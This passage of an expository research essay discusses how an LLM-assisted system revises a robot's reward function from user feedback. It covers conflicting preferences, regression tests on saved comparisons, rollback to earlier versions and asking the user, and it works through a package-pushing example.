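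The calculation doesn't identify the cause of the conflict. The user may have changed their mind, perhaps because the glasses are no longer in the box, or they may have clicked on the wrong video. The reward may also lack a term. For example, if the careful push left the box blocking a doorway, both preferences make sense, but neither progress nor contact captures the reason. The system should show the user the two conflicting comparisons and ask whether both still hold and, if so, what distinguishes them. It shouldn't let the language model resolve the conflict alone, because the model can explain almost any set of answers by adding enough terms to the reward.

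Shi and Knox's system asks the user to choose between pairs of hypothetical runs whose boundary passes through the current region of possible weightings, so some weightings remain whichever run the user prefers. This keeps the number of questions low, but a wrong answer can permanently exclude the right weighting without causing a visible conflict. Only other feedback, such as comments on real videos or a repeated question, can reveal a contradiction. No experiments have tested the framework yet, and its guarantees don't cover reward code that multiplies terms or switches between stages.

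The Bayesian methods handle mistakes better, since an answer that is unlikely under a weighting makes that weighting less plausible without ruling it out. But they can produce a compromise between two contradictory requests without alerting anyone. A system could use probabilities to choose the weights and still run the stricter test to decide when to talk to the user.

### A procedure for correcting the goal

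These ideas suggest a five-step procedure, though the evidence for the steps varies.

1. Keep the first instruction and all feedback in the user's own words, together with the options the user saw. Mark withdrawn requests as withdrawn instead of deleting them. This step has partial experimental support, because lists of active requirements and reminders have recovered some lost requests in conversations with software agents. He and Dragan's method also needs the full record, since a new reward term requires the system to reinterpret all the earlier rewards.

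2. Before training, retest each version on saved examples, such as pairs of runs the user has compared. Experiments show that ranking tests can help people choose between rewards. Using them to catch drift while a language model rewrites a reward is a reasoned proposal.

3. Show the user what has changed since the first version as well as since the last one. This is a reasoned proposal for catching gradual change. The first version may contain misreadings, so it is only a reference point and not a standard.

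4. If a test fails, return to the latest version that passes, and give the model the failed example along with the user's latest request. This is also a reasoned proposal. The system should save the trained policies too, so that going back doesn't require hours of retraining.

5. If feedback conflicts, ask the user. Experiments support asking about ambiguous instructions, with thresholds for deciding when to ask, but the use of an empty feasible region as the trigger is a proposal that rests on geometry alone.

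In the package task, the user says that the box stops short of the target. The model responds with the weights of 3 and 0.5, and the retest fails because a throw now scores higher than a careful push that stops short. The system discards this version, returns to equal weights and asks the model for another way to encourage progress. Weights of 1.5 for progress and 1 for contact would pass, since they correspond to a c of 0.4. They reflect both the user's complaint and their earlier preference. If the retrained robot still stops short, the weights were probably not the problem, and the system should check the training or look for missing terms.

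The saved examples can become outdated. Once the user has taken the glasses out of the box, a comparison that favours gentle contact may block the change they want. Each example needs a link to the request behind it, so that the system can check whether the example still applies when the user withdraws that request. Without these links, the second step would enforce outdated instructions more reliably than the ordinary cycle does.

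Nobody appears to have tested the five steps together. A useful trial would give two groups of users the same task and the same deliberately bad revision, with only one group using the procedure. Researchers could then count how many of each user's stated conditions were still in force at the end, and how many withdrawn conditions still affected the robot. They should also record how often the system interrupted each user.
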